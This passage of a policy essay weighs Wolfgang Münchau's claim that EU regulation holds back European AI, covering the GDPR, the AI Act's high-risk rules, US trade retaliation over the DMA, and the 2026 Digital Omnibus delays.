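Together, the four studies show that the GDPR made data businesses rarer and less profitable, especially small ones. They do not show that the law destroyed them, and none measures the effect on AI directly. They also leave out any privacy gains, which a full assessment of the law would have to include.

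As his one concrete example, Münchau says the GDPR is one of the reasons why Europeans are "still not collecting data from self-driving cars". Taken literally, this is false, since European carmakers do record data on test drives. But the law does make collection harder, because cameras on a car capture faces and number plates, which are personal data. In 2022 the data protection authority of Lower Saxony fined Volkswagen €1.1 million over a test car that was filming traffic near Salzburg to train a driver-assistance system. The car lacked signs telling other road users about the cameras, and Volkswagen had not done the required paperwork. The authority did not object to the research drives themselves. Carmakers can therefore collect the data, but doing so takes extra work and carries some legal risk.

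### How the AI Act could raise costs

In his report, Draghi criticises both the number of rules and their content. The EU has around 100 laws focused on technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks, according to a passage from the report that Collison reproduces in *Draghi on Europe*. That is about ten regulators per member state. Draghi concluded that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply, and that young companies may choose not to operate in the EU.

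Münchau never explains how the AI Act in particular would raise anyone's costs. Luis Garicano, an economist and former member of the European Parliament, does so in Silicon Continent. His example, the teaching software mentioned earlier, is a tutor that continuously adapts lessons to what each child does not yet know. An American entrepreneur who was building one told him that he would stay out of Europe. These are the provisions Garicano has in mind:

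| Provision | What it means for the tutor, according to Garicano |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex III | The tutor is high-risk, because it evaluates learning and directs it |
| AI Act, Article 9 | The maker needs a risk-management system |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 12 | It must control the quality of its data and keep logs |
| AI Act, Article 13 | It must give users information about the system |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee the tutor effectively |
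| AI Act, Article 5(1)(f) | The tutor may not detect a child's frustration and adapt to it |
| GDPR, Article 5(1)(b)–(c) | Recording everything a pupil does is hard to justify |
| GDPR, Article 22 and Recital 71 | Fully automated decisions with significant effects should not concern a child, so a person must review each step |

Rules like these burden small firms most, because a company has to meet many of the requirements before it earns anything in Europe, and much of the cost is the same whether it serves a thousand pupils or a million.

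Garicano overstates the last item. Article 22 covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a pupil a place at a school would qualify, but choosing the next fraction exercise hardly would. Recitals explain a law and do not bind anyone by themselves. Article 14 of the AI Act does not require a teacher to approve every exercise either. The ban on emotion recognition does remove a function, though the company could sell the tutor without it.

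Münchau has a better case on the high-risk label, and even Meyers, who defends the act, partly agrees. In his article on better regulation, Meyers calls the categories crude and gives the same example as Münchau: all AI that evaluates learning outcomes counts as high-risk, including uses with large social benefits. Meyers also points out that the act asks providers to deal only with risks they can reasonably reduce or eliminate, and that it accepts that some risk will remain.

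Meyers worries more about uncertainty. The Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list, so investors might fund a product they think is low-risk and later find that it needs a full compliance programme. Each country also appoints its own authorities, sometimes several for different industries, and they may interpret the same article differently, as happened with the GDPR. A start-up that wants to sell in ten countries may then need legal advice in each, which defeats one purpose of having an EU law.

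Still, none of this can explain much of Europe's existing lag. The high-risk duties do not yet apply, so any harm they have done must have come from scaring off people in advance, like the entrepreneur in Palo Alto. Garicano himself reports that in 2024, before any of the act's duties applied, American companies produced 40 large foundation models, China 15 and the EU three.

### Other explanations

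Anu Bradford, the theorist of the Brussels effect, rejects the idea that regulation caused the gap. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) she names four other causes:

- Europe's capital markets are too shallow to finance risky young companies.
- The single market is still fragmented, so a start-up can't grow across it as an American one grows across the US.
- Harsh bankruptcy laws punish failure and discourage founders from trying.
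- Europe attracts too little talent from abroad.

The law professor Daniel Solove endorses her diagnosis on his blog TeachPrivacy and calls it "magical thinking" to expect that weakening the GDPR and the AI Act will produce European AI.

Meyers gives figures for the first two causes. European companies outside finance get 89% of their financing from loans, against 25% in the US. Banks want collateral and a predictable return, and an AI start-up has neither. He also cites the IMF's estimate that barriers between EU countries amount to a tariff of 45% on manufactured goods and 110% on services. Some of those barriers are themselves regulations, but national ones, and removing them may take more EU law.

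Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026) notes that Europe was losing ground in high-tech research well before the GDPR applied. Europe's share of the world's high-tech research spending fell from 22% in 2003 to 18% in 2013, while the American share fell only from 55% to 53%. Europe was concentrating on cars and other mid-tech industries at the time, which is very close to Münchau's own account of Germany. Bruegel also mentions energy, which he too counts among the main determinants of power. Industrial electricity in the EU cost more than twice as much as in China in 2024.

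Bruegel also argues that China has strict and fast-changing rules on AI, yet its best models are only about two months behind the American ones. This shows that heavy regulation does not necessarily prevent a country from building competitive models, but not that European regulation is harmless, because the two systems restrict different things. China censors what chatbots may say, but according to Draghi's report, China's central institutions can pool data on a scale that European law makes difficult.

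The decline began before the GDPR and the AI Act, so neither law can have started it. This timing is a weaker objection to Münchau's argument, because he blames an attitude and treats the laws as a symptom. That attitude is older than either law, since the German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection act in 1970. However, an attitude is hard to measure, and the adoption figures suggest that it is not uniform across Europe.

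Meyers cites a study by John Van Reenen and colleagues that comes closer to separating the effect of rules from other causes. It found that when Britain was in the EU, the British subsidiaries of American companies used information technology better than local firms did. Both worked under the same laws, so something else must explain the difference. Meyers suggests management, company culture and access to capital. The first two are much the same as Münchau's complaint about the companies.

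## What he would change and what the EU has changed

Münchau put most of his remedies into one short piece, the UnHerd article of 7 February 2025 on Trump's tariffs. He thought the EU could not win a tit-for-tat trade war, but he gives very little argument for the alternatives. Four of the proposals in UnHerd bear on technology:

- Deregulate the European tech sector, but keep the "current intrusive regime" for imported tech services.
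- Switch from data protection to data security.
- Put the capital markets union at the top of the EU's agenda, above Ukraine and the Green Deal.
- Revive the investment agreement with China that Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron championed, and perhaps extend cooperation to AI.

Münchau is not calling for general deregulation. His first proposal would give American companies no relief, and his third would require a good deal of new European law.

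The capital markets union is an old plan to let savings move freely between EU countries, so that a Dutch pension fund could back a Spanish start-up as easily as a Dutch one. Münchau argues that Europe's trade surplus with the US reflects an excess of savings over investment at home. Without the union, he writes, there will not be enough money "to go around for anything". Bradford and Meyers also blame weak capital markets for Europe's lag, so this is the remedy his opponents could most easily accept.

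He calls the China option the most aggressive response and potentially the most effective. If Trump escalated, the EU could help the chip-machine maker ASML find business in China, perhaps in return for Huawei's help with European 5G networks. But Dutch export controls keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, and Münchau does not explain what cooperation on AI would involve. European firms can already download models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without any agreement between governments.

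### Two regimes for technology

The DMA already comes close to a separate regime for foreigners, since six of its seven gatekeepers are American. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, an ITIF report by Broadbent, Balbontin and colleagues (2026), calls the law a discriminatory regime aimed at America's biggest technology companies. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded to similar complaints by saying that EU rules apply "equally and fairly" to every company operating in the EU, LexisNexis reports.

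Regnier is right about the wording of the law. The DMA does not mention nationality. Its main tests concern size: at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, plus a platform with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. A European company of that size would face the same duties.

Münchau's proposal would give up this defence. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, the EU has promised to treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own in the sectors it has opened, which include computer services. A rule that bound OpenAI and exempted Mistral would be very hard to reconcile with that promise. The agreement allows measures necessary to protect privacy, but a government that exempts its own companies from a privacy rule can hardly argue that the rule is necessary. Even the DMA carries some risk of breaching the promise,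 because identical rules can do so if they put foreign suppliers at a competitive disadvantage.

A legal defeat might matter less than American retaliation, since the organisation's appeals body stopped working in 2019. Washington has been threatening the EU over its digital rules for more than a year:

- In August 2025 Trump threatened countries that hinder American digital companies with tariffs and restrictions on chip exports, according to Fortune (2025).
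- In December, less than two weeks after the fine on X, the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European services. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists SAP, DHL and Mistral among the companies it named.
- In April 2026 the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, confirmed talks with the Commission on the DMA, "really for the first time ever", in words that ITIF quotes.
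- In June the European Parliament approved the trade deal with the US by 440 votes to 151. Stan (2026), in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*, thought the vote left open whether the DMA and DSA would survive American pressure.
- In July 25 members of Congress asked Trump for trade investigations, as Foo (2026), in *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*, reported. Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA for steering users of its search engine and app store towards its own services. Trump announced an investigation the next day (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

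Trump chose Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US impose tariffs once it has itself found a foreign practice unfair. According to DW, he has relied on it since the Supreme Court struck down most of his earlier tariffs. The tariffs can fall on companies that have nothing to do with technology. In October the digital-rights campaigner Penfrat (2026) shared a Politico report that Washington would not lower its tariffs on European steel unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA.

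Washington already treats the EU's neutral laws as discriminatory, but American officials have to argue that case. An openly two-tier law would give them proof, and Mistral, which stands to gain from deregulation at home, is already on their list. The plan also conflicts with Münchau's later view that Europe gains most from using AI. Much of the AI that European firms use is American, so those firms would bear part of the cost of any strict rules on imports.

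### Data protection and data security

Münchau gives only one sentence to switching from data protection to data security, so he may have meant something milder than the words suggest. Data security keeps out intruders and prevents leaks, while data protection also limits what the organisation holding the data can do with it. If a clinic encrypts its patients' records perfectly and then sells them to an insurer without telling anyone, it has no security problem, but it has broken the GDPR.

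*The EU has let US tech giants run riot* (Riekeles and Ryan, 2025) cites US court documents showing that Meta uses information people give it for one service to support unrelated parts of its business, including targeted advertising. Riekeles and Ryan argue that this violates purpose limitation. Because no hacker is involved, a law confined to security would not cover it.

The GDPR already requires organisations to keep data secure. A full switch would keep that duty and drop the others. People would lose the right to see, correct or delete what an organisation holds about them, and the organisation would no longer need a legal ground or a stated purpose to process that data. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights as workers, according to Turki (2026) in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage.

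AI developers would gain a lot, but the EU could not make the switch through ordinary legislation. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal force as the treaties, requires organisations to process personal data for specified purposes and on a legitimate basis, and gives people the right to see and correct their data.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed its own changes, the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025, nine months after Münchau's piece. They cover the AI Act, the GDPR, the cookie rules and the Data Act, which governs access to data from connected devices. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports a claim that the package would save €5 billion by 2029. The package consists of two bills, one on AI and one on data, and only the AI bill has become law.

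The Commission wanted the start of the high-risk AI duties to depend on when the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were ready. The duties would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidance were ready, or twelve months after for products, and no later than set final dates (CMS, *Digital omnibus on AI*). Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, preferred fixed dates (A&O Shearman, 2026). They chose the Commission's final dates, so the duties start as late as the original proposal would have allowed.

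Parliament approved the text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start.

| | AI Act as adopted | Now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the act's list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
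| National "sandboxes", where companies can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the heavier-than-expected compliance burden to late standards and late preparations by national authorities. It states that the level of protection stays the same, and does not say that the duties themselves were wrong.

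The EU did make some duties lighter. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, but they must take measures to help them do so. AI inside a regulated product counts as a safety component only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce a danger, so a feature that only saves energy or helps the user does not count. Concessions for small companies now extend, where appropriate, to companies with fewer than 750 employees. The AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, though the Commission can add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

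Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She believes that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels has only given itself more time. That seems a little harsh, because the machinery exemption and the narrower definition of a safety component do exempt some products. Her criticism is fair for the uses the act lists as high-risk. Garicano's AI tutor gets sixteen more months before it faces almost the same duties, and the ban on detecting a child's frustration has applied throughout.

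The GDPR changes have gone more slowly. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company just because someone else could identify the person behind it. The EU's data protection authorities objected, and most of the dispute since has been about this clause. The Council of the EU announced a common position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position keeps the existing definition. The position would still make it easier to train AI on personal data, including sensitive data under new safeguards, and would drop the consent requirement for some cookies, such as those that measure a site's audience.

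Parliament had not yet settled its position then, and the changes were still proposals in mid-November. Few people outside the governments liked the Council's compromise. Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main business federation, complained that it was a step in entirely the wrong direction (*Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*). The privacy group noyb had already attacked a leaked draft on AI training as "digital expropriation" (*KI*).

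### How close is this to his remedies?

| Münchau, February 2025 | Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|
| Deregulate European tech | Partly: later dates and some lighter duties, for companies from any country |
| Keep the strict regime for imports | No separate regime; the DMA and DSA stay as they are |
| Replace data protection with data security | No: the GDPR stays, with looser rules proposed for AI training |
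| Capital markets union first | Not part of the package |
| Cooperate with China on AI | Not part of the package |

The EU's changes differ from Münchau's proposal mainly in who benefits. He wanted to exempt European companies and hold others to the rules, whereas the Omnibus gives OpenAI the same extra time as Mistral. Riekeles and Ryan argue that the data bill would go further and favour American companies. They say Google and Meta have collected the most data, often illegally, and that the new rules would legalise its use for AI and leave European competitors unable to catch up. If they are right, the EU is doing almost the opposite of what Münchau proposed.

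The data bill's one real security measure is a modest change to how companies report cyber incidents. The Commission wanted a single European portal for these reports. The Council prefers national portals, which would save less work for a company operating in ten countries.

### Pause, repeal or enforce

Mario Draghi called in September 2025 for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules until the EU better understood their drawbacks. The Omnibus does roughly that, though National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to read it as a broad pause. The earlier bans and the rules for general-purpose models continued to apply.

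The law professor Thibault Schrepel answered Draghi in *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, published in The Regulatory Review. A pause, he writes, exposes a law's design flaws without repairing them. He points to the late addition of rules for general-purpose models and expects technology to break the design again. He wants the law to provide for collecting data on its effects. If reported incidents or small firms' compliance costs passed a set threshold, legislators would have to revise the law.

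The Commission's first plan included a little of this, because when the duties started depended on whether the standards were ready. The fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but if the standards are not ready by then, the EU would have to choose between another delay and enforcing rules that companies cannot easily follow.

Garicano would go further than a delay. In the title of his Silicon Continent post, he asks why the AI Act is so hard to kill, and he objects to what the act requires, which a later deadline does not change. Repeal would help his tutoring company more than anything in the Omnibus would. But it would leave the GDPR in place, which accounts for two of his eight provisions, and it would remove protections in areas such as policing and credit, where a bad system can do far more harm than a bad maths exercise.

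Riekeles and Ryan want the EU to enforce its existing rules, not pause or repeal them. They blame the dominance of American firms on Europe's failure to do so, above all in Ireland, where most of the largest firms have their European headquarters. Enforcing purpose limitation alone, they claim, would effectively break up every American giant and give European start-ups room to grow. They want the other national authorities to use a vote at the European Data Protection Board to compel Ireland to act.

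Their proposal would achieve part of what Münchau wanted without discriminating, since the same rule would bind every company and hurt those that break it most. It also fits the finding that the GDPR cost small technology companies a lot and the largest almost nothing, though fixed compliance costs could explain that too. But strict enforcement would not make compliance cheaper for small firms, and a start-up that cannot raise money can do little with a gap in the market. They also accused the Commission of holding back for fear of offending Trump. The fines imposed on X and Google after their article appeared weaken that charge for the DSA and DMA, but not for the GDPR, which national authorities enforce.

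### The Commission in autumn 2026

The Commission has not adopted Münchau's view of regulation. In October it still said on its web page *AI Act* that the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally", and it presented simplification as help with compliance. A month earlier its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had made a pledge on AI and set out a vision of Europe shaping the AI race. Members of the European Parliament had mixed reactions, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). The sceptics replied, much as Münchau had in 2020, that most of the leading developers are outside Europe.
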